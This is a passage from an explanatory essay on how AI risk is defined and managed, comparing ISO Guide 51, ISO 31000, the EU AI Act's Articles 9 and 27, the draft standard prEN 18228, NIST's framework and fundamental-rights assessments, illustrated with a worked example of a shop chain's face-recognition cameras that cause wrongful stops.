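In the second row, shoppers as a whole gain $100,000, so the system would pass a test based on the sum. It would fail Hansson's test, because members of the minority lose on average so that other people can have cheaper groceries. With the second guard, both groups gain. Even then the exchange may not be fair, since a member of the minority is still six times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly stopped on a given visit. The averages also measure every harm in dollars, and *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that using one scale for all harms depends on controversial value judgements.

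Pedestrians who share the road with driverless taxis can more plausibly be described as part of a fair exchange than the women whom Grok depicted undressed, who got nothing in return. If the taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, someone who walks across San Francisco every day is safer with them on the road, although she never agreed to them.

Requiring consent is also workable for images like these, because there is one identifiable person to ask and ordinary life can go on if she refuses. The EU AI Act's ban on making such images without explicit consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The objection to requiring consent is therefore weak when someone has picked out a particular victim, though it remains strong when a risk is spread thinly over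 thousands of strangers.

The harder problem for Hansson is how much to include in the "system" that has to benefit everyone. The chain could argue that face recognition is part of modern retailing, which surely benefits minority shoppers by more than $1.02 a visit. If the system is defined widely enough, almost any practice would pass. One way to limit this is to count only benefits that would disappear without the risk. Shoppers could have both the cheap groceries and the second guard, so the groceries cannot justify the 300 wrong stops that the guard would prevent.

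## Risk as the probability and severity of harm

Safety engineers define risk by the harm a product may do to people, so they would count a wrong stop even if it cost the shop chain nothing. Their definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and the AI Act uses almost the same words.

### From Guide 51 to the AI Act

Guide 51 treats risk as a combination of two things, the "probability of occurrence of harm" and how severe the harm would be. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The guide defines tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society", whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation sets its own criteria.

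The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act referred to risk without defining it. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) noted that the proposed risk management process closely resembled the one in Guide 51. He recommended using the guide's definitions, but acknowledged that ISO 31000 offered a competing definition of risk. In the final text, legislators adopted Guide 51's definition in Article 3(2), changing only "occurrence" to "an occurrence".

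The definition still caused difficulties for drafters of European standards. In late 2024, the Commission was preparing to amend its standards request to resolve these difficulties by spelling out the Act's wording, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Commission issued the updated request in June 2025.

The Act does not define harm. Schuett suggests defining it as any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, the three things that Article 9 protects. This definition is wider than Guide 51's because it includes rights, but narrower because damage to property or the environment does not count in itself. Higher electricity bills for a data centre's neighbours are a harm in the ordinary sense, but a provider following Article 9 would have no clear reason to record them.

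### From hazard to harm

Guide 51 breaks an accident into stages. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wet floor. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, as when someone walks across the floor. A hazardous event, such as a slip, can then cause harm, such as a broken wrist.

At the shop chain, the hazard is that the software can match a face to the wrong person. Shoppers are in a hazardous situation when they pass a camera in a shop where guards act on alerts. The hazardous event is a false alert, and the harm is the accusation and whatever follows from it.

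These stages help an analyst to estimate the probability of harm, which depends on exposure, on the event and on the chance of avoiding the harm once the event has happened. For a single visit,

*p*(harm) = *p*(scan) × *p*(false alert, given a scan) × *p*(stop, given a false alert)

The cameras scan everyone, so the first term is 1. The software produces 400 false alerts in 1,000,000 visits, so the second term is 0.0004. Guards act on every alert, so the third term is also 1. The probability of a wrong stop is therefore 0.04%, and at $1,500 of harm per stop, the expected harm is $0.60 per visit. If a second guard, at a cost of two cents a visit, catches 300 of the 400 false alerts, the third term falls to 0.25 and the expected harm to $0.15.

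The $0.60 counts as risk whether or not the chain loses anything. The chain's own cost is only the compensation it pays, which averages four cents a visit.

The "combination" of probability and severity need not be their product. A one-in-a-million chance of a $600,000 injury also has an expected cost of $0.60 per visit, but many people would consider it worse than a much larger chance of a false accusation. Multiplying also requires putting a price on the accusation. An analyst who doubts the $1,500 figure can keep probability and severity separate, for example by placing each risk in a grid with one on each axis. It is harder to say whether anyone can measure interference with a right in this way.

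### The steps of Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The right-hand column shows how the article's main steps apply to the firm that sells the face-recognition software.

| Step | What the provider must do | Software for the shop chain |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Wrong stops, especially of minority shoppers |
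| Estimate and evaluate | Consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A wrong stop on 0.04% of visits, at $1,500 each |
| Learn from use | Evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after sale | Reports that guards ignore the instructions |
| Reduce | Change the design, then add protective measures, then provide information and training | More accurate matching, then a second check, then a warning about poor light |
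| Judge the remainder | Ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and overall, is acceptable | Sell the software, improve it or withdraw it |

The order of measures in the fourth row comes from Guide 51 and affects what the supplier must do. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier could treat the risk of errors in poor light by warning the chain about it, but Article 9 requires the supplier first to eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The supplier must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

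The provider repeats the steps until the residual risk is acceptable. Schuett concludes that if the provider cannot achieve this, it must stop developing and deploying the system. This is not explicit in Article 9, but it is hard to see what else the requirement could mean.

Schuett also proposes that a risk should count as known if a company could have discovered it with reasonable effort, for instance from an incident database or prominent press coverage. Under this standard, a face recognition supplier could hardly claim ignorance of false matches after the Rite Aid case. For risks that have not yet materialised, he suggests that companies should search harder when the possible damage is greater.

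Another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Providers therefore do not have to answer for things they cannot influence, such as a violent guard. But a serious harm that no design change or instruction would reduce can also fall outside Article 9, even though it fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2).

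It is also unclear whether a shopper could sue a provider for neglecting Article 9. In some countries, including Germany, a victim can claim damages more easily if the broken rule exists to protect individuals. Schuett left open whether Article 9 is such a rule. He noted that a recital in the proposal mentioned risks to affected persons, which supports that reading, but that the article could also be read as a rule about how providers organise themselves.

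### Why EU bodies turned away from the organisational definition

In a 2024 brief, Joint Research Centre researchers saw "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing the risks that AI systems may pose to individuals. They suggested using existing standards for other EU product-safety laws as a model.

Changing the definition would affect more than the risk register. For example, the brief recommends that providers choose data quality measures that fit the risks to people, not just broader organisational aims. It also calls for standards that follow a product from conception until after sale. Guidance alone would not be enough, because a document without requirements cannot support a presumption of conformity. According to its disclaimer, the brief presents its authors' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

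The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality-management standard on similar grounds, although it normally prefers to reuse international standards. In 2022, Schuett had expected European standards on AI risk to resemble the international ones, since standards bodies usually aim for compatibility.

Both bodies objected that a law meant to protect people from a company's products cannot define danger by the company's own objectives. Neither argued that ISO 31000 is a poor way to run a company, which can reasonably organise its affairs around those objectives. The Joint Research Centre even suggested that the new quality-management standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

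### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18228 would turn Article 9 into detailed requirements. The version circulated in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. Its scope says the document is "not intended for" "managing risk faced by organizations", the phrase ISO uses to describe the purpose of ISO 31000, so the drafters clearly distinguish their standard from that one.

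Much of the draft's vocabulary comes from the medical device field. For example, it takes its definition of a "risk management file", the records of the risk management process, from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. Providers must set criteria for acceptable risk, identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and control the risks, and keep monitoring them after sale. The draft's annexes give examples of hazards and discuss fundamental rights and ISO 31000.

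The scope seems to have narrowed during drafting. In February 2026 ETUC described a standard that covered potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large" and explicitly considered the needs of vulnerable people, but noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the May draft mentions neither those impacts nor vulnerable people. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, still includes a Slovenian summary that closely matches the earlier description. In that summary, the standard is for people affected by AI products as well as those who provide or use them, while the May version is for organisations that provide AI systems.

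The new wording still protects shoppers, because a false accusation can affect their rights and perhaps their safety. The draft includes damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A polluted river would count if people drank from it, but the death of its fish would not count by itself, although it would under Guide 51.

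The European public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, but national consultation dates varied. SFS (2026), Finland's standards body, took comments until 9 July. The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists the draft at €173.40 or more. The text is still a draft, and iTeh Standards' catalogue forecasts publication on 30 March 2027, eight months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Earlier timetables have slipped, however. The deadline for the Act's standards was moved from April to August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

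CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional procedure in October 2025 to save time. If a draft passes its enquiry, they can publish it without a further vote and leave the comments for the next edition (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Critics of a draft could therefore get changes sooner if it fails its enquiry, as the quality-management standard did.

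### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Two software suppliers using the same definition of risk could therefore reach different decisions about the same product. A supplier that accepts one wrong stop in 2,000 visits could sell it as it is, since the actual rate is one in 2,500. A supplier that accepts only one in 5,000 would have to lower the rate, and the second guard's check would be enough because it reduces the rate to one in 10,000.

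There is good reason to leave the acceptable level of risk open, because a single limit would make little sense for products as different as exam-marking software and a robot surgeon. Providers also have less freedom than under ISO/IEC 42001. They must take account of the "state of the art", meaning generally accepted good practice, and an authority can challenge the result. If most suppliers already build in a second check, a supplier that omits it will have trouble defending its criteria. But this comparison helps buyers only if other suppliers are careful.

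A provider's objectives can also come back in when it decides which risks are acceptable. Schuett interprets acceptable risk in light of society's values and the Act's high level of protection, but adds that providers may want to consider their own risk appetite. A provider that gives its appetite much weight will record the shoppers' losses in full and then accept them for commercial reasons, much as Chain A did. The provider also produces the estimates that it compares with its criteria, so it has an incentive to skew them in its favor.

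### Uses the provider did not intend

The provider's analysis starts from the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the supplier's instructions say that a guard must compare the photographs before approaching anyone, a guard who relies on the alert alone is misusing the product. The supplier must still consider this misuse, because the Act covers misuse that "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" may cause, and busy guards predictably skip steps. The draft standard adds that such misuse can be intentional.

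A manager might instead use the cameras to find out which employees meet a union organiser. The supplier could argue that it had no reason to expect this. But once reports of the practice reach its monitoring system, it has to evaluate the risk, even if the use was unforeseeable at first. Suppliers are therefore responsible only for what they can anticipate or learn about, which leaves the first victims unprotected.

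A broad definition of risk also fails to protect people harmed by a system to which the risk management duty does not apply, as the case of Grok shows. People had used AI to undress women in photographs for years before Grok's image editing became widely available, so the misuse was easy to foresee. But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and general image generators are not on the Act's lists, so legislators had to add a separate ban.

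### Small harms to many people

A supplier could consider an expected harm of $0.60 per visit trivial and adopt a criterion that accepts anything below $1. If it sells the software to 50 chains of the same size, every visit will still meet the criterion, but guards will wrongly stop 20,000 people a year, at a total cost to those people of $30 million.

Frequent shoppers have a similar problem. If errors on different visits are independent, someone who makes 300 visits a year to shops with this software has an 11% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once. For a member of the minority in the example, whose chance is 0.12% per visit, the yearly chance is 30%. Few people would call that acceptable, although no single visit looks dangerous and the shops may belong to many companies.

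Article 9 requires providers to judge the overall residual risk as well as the risk from each hazard. This should stop a provider from dividing a large risk into many small hazards and accepting them one at a time. It is less clear that "overall" means adding up the harm to everyone the system affects, and the requirement does not cover other providers' products. The Act's separate rules on systemic risk apply only to the most capable general-purpose models.

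A supplier could largely solve the problem for its own product by capping the yearly number of wrong stops and the yearly risk to a frequent shopper. Only someone who can see the whole market, such as a regulator, could do the same for all suppliers together.

### Harm compared with what?

The figures for the shop example assume that guards would stop no innocent shoppers without the software. Suppose instead that the guards used to rely on instinct and wrongly stopped 500 people a year. In that case, the software has reduced the expected harm from $0.75 to $0.60 per visit. Whether it causes $600,000 of harm or prevents $150,000 depends on the baseline.

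Philosophers often use a counterfactual account, on which an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. If *w*₁ is the person's well-being with the act and *w*₀ is their well-being without it, the harm is *w*₀ − *w*₁ whenever this is positive. The account applies to each person separately. If the guards would have left all 400 of the software's victims alone, the software harms 400 people and spares 500 others. Those 400 may have a complaint even though there are fewer victims in total.

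Competition between suppliers creates a hard case for this account. Suppose the chain was always going to install face recognition, and a rival's product would have led guards to accuse the same 400 shoppers. The supplier that won the contract left none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The rival sold nothing, so it did not harm them either. It seems to follow that neither company harmed anyone, although guards accused 400 innocent people because of faulty software. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption, and any company could exploit it by pointing to a competitor that would have done the same.

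One reply adapts Derek Parfit's idea, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that several people can together cause a harm even when no individual makes a difference. On this view, the right comparison is with a world in which neither company supplied the software. That gives the expected answer here, but someone has to decide which alternatives to remove, including whether to remove the guards' instinct if it would have led them to the same 400 people. Removing it means comparing the shoppers' treatment with how the chain ought to treat them, which requires a view of what shoppers are entitled to.

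Product-safety practice mostly avoids the problem by counting the injury itself. If a saw cuts off a carpenter's finger, the manufacturer records the injury without asking whether the carpenter would have lost the finger to another saw. This method is simple and hard to evade, but it leaves out injuries the product prevents.

### The NIST framework as a mixed case

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that combines the two approaches. Version 1.0, from January 2023, defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. It adapts this wording from ISO 31000. When the consequences are bad, it describes risk in terms of the likelihood and magnitude of harm.

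The framework covers three broad kinds of harm. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, groups and society. Harm to an organisation includes lost money and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the natural environment, supply chains or the financial system. At the shop chain, both the shoppers' $600,000 and the chain's $40,000 in compensation would belong in the analysis.

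NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and notes that laws and social norms can influence that readiness. The framework therefore resembles Guide 51 in how an organisation looks for risks and ISO 31000 in how it decides whether to accept them. However, it recommends stopping development or deployment when the risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening.

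NIST added a generative AI profile to the framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics mostly concern groups, society and the environment. A list of harms can protect outsiders from a company's choice of objectives, but someone still has to choose which harms to include.

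### What a list of harms leaves out

Defenders of objective-relative risk have a good argument that defining risk as harm leaves out benefits. Suppose human taxi drivers in a city injure ten pedestrians a year, and driverless taxis covering the same distance would injure six. A list of the driverless taxis' harms would include the six injuries but not the four prevented. A city that applies ISO 31000 with the objective of reducing injuries would also record the possible gain, and would count delaying the switch as a risk.

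Objectives also help when reducing one harm increases another. To make fewer mistakes with minority faces, the software supplier may need to collect more photographs of minority customers, which intrudes on their privacy. Schuett mentions this kind of trade-off between fairness and privacy, and says that where to set the thresholds is an unsolved problem in AI ethics. A list of harms can include both without indicating how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. An organisation with explicit objectives has to weight them, and other people can then criticise the weights.

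The argument is weaker when the benefits go to someone other than the people who bear the risk. In the taxi example, pedestrians bear the risk and also receive the benefit. At the shop chain, the company would weigh its own $300,000 reduction in theft against other people's losses, using weights it chose.

A standard that defines risk as harm can still consider benefits at a later stage. Under ISO 14971, if a device's residual risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer can examine whether the medical benefits outweigh that risk. This comparison is easier to justify because the patient usually stands to gain from the device. Like ISO 14971, the AI draft has headings for evaluating residual risk and for checking that risk control is complete, but it lacks the heading for benefit-risk analysis that ISO 14971 places between them. An AI provider that wants to count benefits may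 therefore have to build them into its criteria for acceptable risk, where outsiders will find it harder to see whose benefits were counted.

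## Risk to fundamental rights

Each year, 999,000 of the shop chain's million visits end without an alert, so an analyst who counts harm records nothing for them. A rights-based framing covers these visits too, because the software scans a face on every visit.

### How a right differs from an interest

People have an interest in anything that would make their lives go better, such as cheap groceries or a short queue. A decision-maker may weigh one person's interest against another's and favour the larger. Rights restrict such trade-offs. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints" because they limit how anyone may pursue a goal, however valuable.

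A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, but most can be limited if whoever interferes with them can justify it. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the interference must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and either serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means roughly that no milder measure would work as well and that the gain is worth the intrusion.

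Rights still allow costs and benefits to be weighed under the last condition, but an interference that fails an earlier condition is ruled out before that weighing. The chain already has a problem with the legal basis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, forbids organisations to identify people by their faces unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Walking past a sign at the door very likely does not count as explicit consent. If no exception applies, the scans are unlawful however much theft they prevent.

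Suppose a national law did allow the scans. Preventing theft is a legitimate aim, and the cameras cut theft by $300,000. The chain would then have to consider milder measures. If locked cabinets at the same cost would cut theft by $250,000, the chain could still argue that it needs the cameras because they are slightly more effective. But only the extra $50,000, or five cents per face scanned, would count in favour of scanning. The second guard from the earlier examples would not change this part of the argument, because the cameras would still scan everyone.

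A British case shows that interfering with someone's rights can be unlawful even without any measurable loss. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to face-recognition cameras that South Wales Police had used near him in Cardiff. Officers had not stopped him, and the software almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the police had interfered unlawfully with his private life, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

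The same judgment gives less support to adding up the effects of a million scans. Bridges argued that the court should consider the effect on everybody in the crowd. The court answered that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because other people also experience it. On that view, the chain's million scans matter because each one needs a legal basis, but their number adds little when a judge decides whether the scanning is proportionate.

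The wrongful stops also raise a question of equality. Guards wrongly stop members of the minority on 0.12% of their visits and everyone else on 0.02%. EU law on racial equality covers shops. It treats a seemingly neutral practice as discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If the software supplier halved both error rates, guards would wrongly stop 200 people instead of 400, but members of the minority would still be six times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly stopped on a visit. If the error rate for everyone else instead rose to the minority's, the groups would be equal, but guards would wrongly stop 1,200 people. An assessment of the harm therefore needs both the number of people wrongly stopped and the difference in rates between the groups.

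### Who has to assess rights

Several legal and voluntary instruments require or encourage organisations to look for effects on rights before anyone goes to court.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What they should do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess effects on rights before first use and notify an authority | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
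| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Ensure that somebody assesses and reduces risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those states |
| HUDERIA | Anyone who chooses to use it | Follow a method for such an assessment | Voluntary |
| UN Guiding Principles | States, and companies of every size | Companies look for, prevent and remedy harm to human rights | Voluntary, though some laws draw on them |
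| EU sustainability reporting | Large companies | Report effects on people and the environment as well as on the company's finances | Binding on the companies covered |

The European Commission's *Article 27*, an online copy of the original text, lists six elements of a fundamental rights impact assessment. A deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, describe how humans will oversee the system, and say what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

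The shop chain would probably not have to do any of this. *Recital 96*, in the Act's preamble, links "private entities providing public services" to areas such as education, healthcare and housing, and selling groceries does not fit easily among them. Article 9 requires the firm that supplies the software to look for risks to rights, but Article 27 would then place no such duty on the chain, which decides whether to scan its customers. A public library with the same cameras would have that duty. The chain would still need an assessment under the GDPR, which requires one for large-scale use of biometric data, but that assessment concentrates on the processing of personal data.

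Even for deployers it covers, Article 27 is closer to a harm-centred assessment than its name suggests. It refers to "specific risks of harm" and does not require the deployer to decide whether an interference with rights is necessary, or to abandon the system if it isn't. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) suggests a fuller procedure in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI. FRA recommends that an organisation describe the system, identify the people affected, try to reduce the effects on them, and finally judge whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify it. The organisation would make this judgement by comparing the system with ways of reaching the same goal without AI, such as the locked cabinets.

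The July 2026 amendments made Article 27 easier to comply with. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a deployer may now refer to its GDPR assessment or copy parts of it where that assessment already meets an obligation under the article. But an organisation that has thought only about privacy may be tempted to reuse that work without assessing the risks to other fundamental rights.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed that month. The convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose how, so shoppers' protection depends on their government. The convention also requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

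An organisation using HUDERIA, the method that the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted two months later, first screens a system and its context for risk factors. It then consults the people affected, assesses the effects on their rights, plans how to reduce those effects and reviews the results as circumstances change. It judges each possible effect by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

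These criteria resemble those in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted them, wanted companies to examine risks to people as well as risks to the business. Companies may do this within their ordinary risk management, provided that it covers more than risks to the company itself. The principles judge severity by scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it reaches) and remediability (whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position). At the chain, a public accusation of theft is fairly grave, and an apology repairs only part of the harm. Each scan is mild, but the scans reach everyone, and if someone steals the stored face data, shoppers cannot change their faces as they would a password.

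The principles differ from the judgment in the Bridges case on scope, because a company following them has to consider how many people it scans. According to the commentary on the principles, good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect rights, so the chain could not use cheaper groceries to make up for false accusations, as it might when adding up gains and losses. If a company cannot deal with every problem at once, it should start with the most severe.

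### Double materiality

Accountants call information "material" if omitting it could change the decisions of people who read a company's reports. For investors, this means information about whatever affects the company's finances, which is also the focus of the American 10-K filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined. Under the "double materiality" test in the EU's sustainability reporting rules, a company must report matters that significantly affect its finances, and also its own significant effects on people or the environment, even if those don't affect its finances.

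Compensation of $40,000 a year is too small to matter to a large retailer's investors. Four hundred false accusations, most of them against one minority, could still be material because of their effect on people. The reporting standards use the UN criteria to judge severity and, for possible human rights harms, give severity precedence over likelihood.

This is probably the clearest existing model of how a company could record its own risks and other people's in the same register without converting one into the other. However, the company itself assesses which effects are significant, and it can satisfy a reporting rule by disclosing a problem without fixing it. EU legislators have also reduced the number of companies that must report.

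### Can a right be at risk by degrees?

The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm and applies the term to fundamental rights. Many legal scholars find this combination strange. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016), in *A risk to a right?*, discussed the same combination in the draft GDPR, which required assessments of "risks to the rights and freedoms" of individuals. They warned that merging the two ideas could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, examined the tension between rights and risk in the adopted GDPR. They understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do.

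If rights are boundaries, a risk score looks out of place. A company that is not entitled to read people's faces does not become partly entitled by reading fewer of them. In practice, managers are used to reducing a risk until it is small enough and accepting the rest, but they have no authority to accept what remains of an unjustified interference with someone else's right. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission stated that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

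Defenders of grading point out that courts do it routinely. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos argued in 2025 that an assessment should combine objective measures, people's own perceptions and the real-life consequences of an interference. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites their work for the point that EU judges have to measure how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate. Courts have even put a monetary value on interferences, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

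The result depends heavily on the price assigned to each scan. If the chain valued each scan at 30 cents, its million scans would cancel the $300,000 fall in theft. At one cent, they would offset only $10,000 of it, and no market exists to settle which figure is right. Gasiola and colleagues therefore prefer ordinal scales, which rank interferences as more or less serious without stating by how much. A ranking is easier to defend because most people would agree that a false accusation in front of the neighbours is worse than an unnoticed scan, even if they could not say how many scans equal one accusation.

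Much of the disagreement disappears once an analyst separates the probability and seriousness of an interference from its justification. The first two vary by degree, but whether an interference is justified has a yes-or-no answer, even if the answer is hard to find. FRA makes a similar distinction. It treats any potential interference with a right as a risk, which providers and deployers can assess, but leaves it to the courts to decide whether someone has violated the right. The cameras at the chain scan everyone, so there is no probability of being scanned to estimate, but it is uncertain whether a court would allow the scans.

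The remaining objection is that a manager may treat a "low" score as permission for an interference, which is dangerous. Using the scale from "low" to "very high" to decide which interferences to examine first is harmless.

### Two steps, and "risk hacking"

Gasiola and colleagues go further and argue that the AI Act needs some quantification, because legislators who do not want to regulate every system in the same way have to sort them somehow. They interpret the Act in two steps:

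1. Weigh the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system. The result is the risk it would pose without regulation.
2. Weigh the reduction in risk that regulation would bring against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. The result is a ban, a set of requirements or no intervention.

The Act, for example, bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes. On this reading, the permitted systems interfere just as deeply as the banned ones, but their purpose justifies a lower classification.

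Under the first step, the chain's cameras would count as less risky if they prevented $700,000 of theft instead of $300,000, although nothing would have changed for the shoppers. A rights lawyer would rather say that a good purpose can justify an interference without making it smaller. Including the chain's gains in the measure of other people's risk hides those gains from anyone who sees only the final score. Gasiola and colleagues limit this problem by holding that no purpose outweighs an interference with the core of a right.

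They also argue that the Act puts severity before probability. Its ban on police use of live face recognition in public places has exceptions, but it applies regardless of how likely harm is. The areas on the list of high-risk uses were likewise chosen because effects there are severe. A low probability of harm matters only afterwards, when a provider argues that its own system poses no significant risk.

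Screening harms by severity first, rather than multiplying severity by probability, can change which harms a regulator addresses. For example, one harm might have a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 per use, and another a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 20. Multiplying gives 0.01 for the grave harm and 0.05 for the mild one, so a regulator with a threshold of 0.02 would address only the mild one. If the regulator instead began by discarding every harm with a severity below 100, it would address only the grave one. Screening by severity first suits rights better, because a terrible violation is not dismissed for being rare. But it may exclude mild interferences that affect everybody, such as the scans. Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn that small harms on social media can accumulate into a large risk.

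Another warning from Gasiola and colleagues is about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest score. Suppose the software supplier tests its product on 1,000 visits. If the true rate is one wrong stop in 2,500 visits, it has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. It could then report zero probability and zero risk, and it would have a reason to stop testing. A cautious analyst would use the upper end of the plausible range, which after 1,000 visits without a wrong stop is about 0.3%, more than seven times the true rate. The score also depends on which event is assessed. The probability of a wrong stop is 0.04% per visit, but on an average day there is a two-in-three chance that guards wrongly stop somebody in one of the shops. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice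 visible.

Providers classify their own systems. A system in a sensitive area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. When FRA interviewed people working on the same system, they sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Providers who use the exemption must record its use in an EU database, but the July 2026 amendments shortened the required entry.

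### How organisations assess rights in practice

FRA studied AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Its researchers carried out 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025: 11 with providers, 10 with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. They also spoke to 18 members of the public.

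None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, as FRA had also found in 2020. Awareness of discrimination had grown since then but did not always lead to action. One employer measured its system's bias by gender and age but introduced no new process or policy afterwards.

The gaps were widest for rights specific to a field. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. At one organisation that used AI in asylum cases, respect for the right to asylum was an "unspoken premise". Yet an expert explained that if dialect-recognition software misidentifies an applicant's dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. When interviewees discussed protective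 measures, they relied heavily on human oversight, although a tired official may trust the software's output without checking it.

These findings are based on few interviews, and FRA does not present them as representative. Organisations willing to talk to a rights agency may be more careful than most, in which case typical practice is worse. The interviews took place before the high-risk rules applied and before there was a template for Article 27 assessments, so they show what organisations do when nobody requires more of them. Several interviewees asked for a checklist or questionnaire. That would help with rights they had never thought of, but in a pilot of a similar Dutch assessment, some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry it out.

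Guidance such as the annex on rights in prEN 18228 may help, but the agency's main conclusion is that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

### Where rights give less protection

Rights can conflict, as fairness and privacy do when a provider needs data on customers' ethnicity to check its software for bias. Several of FRA's interviewees were unsure how to handle this. One way is to apply proportionality, as the July 2026 amendments do to protect both rights without ranking them. The text on EUR-Lex allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

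Many conflicts have no rule to settle them, so a company has to reason for itself. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose that the company work through increasingly specific scenarios, settle conflicts by proportionality and revise its conclusions when new facts emerge. They acknowledge that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared for this. But a company that follows an explicit method at least leaves reasons a court can check.

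Another complaint is that rights protect individuals better than groups. A court may consider each scan trivial, as in the Bridges case, and no single shopper can tell whether a wrong stop was related to ethnicity. Discrimination law addresses part of this problem because it compares groups. The gap between 0.12% and 0.02% is itself evidence, and a shopper who relies on it does not have to prove what caused a particular error. This works for groups that the law recognises, but not for harms with no individual victim, such as damage to public debate.

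Rights were also designed mainly to restrain governments. The EU Charter addresses EU institutions and member states, and the UN principles that address every company are voluntary. Legislators have filled much of this gap by writing rights into laws that bind companies directly, including the GDPR and the racial equality rules. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million over a system that scanned everyone entering certain shops to find people whom courts had banned from them. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states can also have a duty to protect people from one another. Rights therefore often bind companies, but only as far as legislators and courts have extended the protection.

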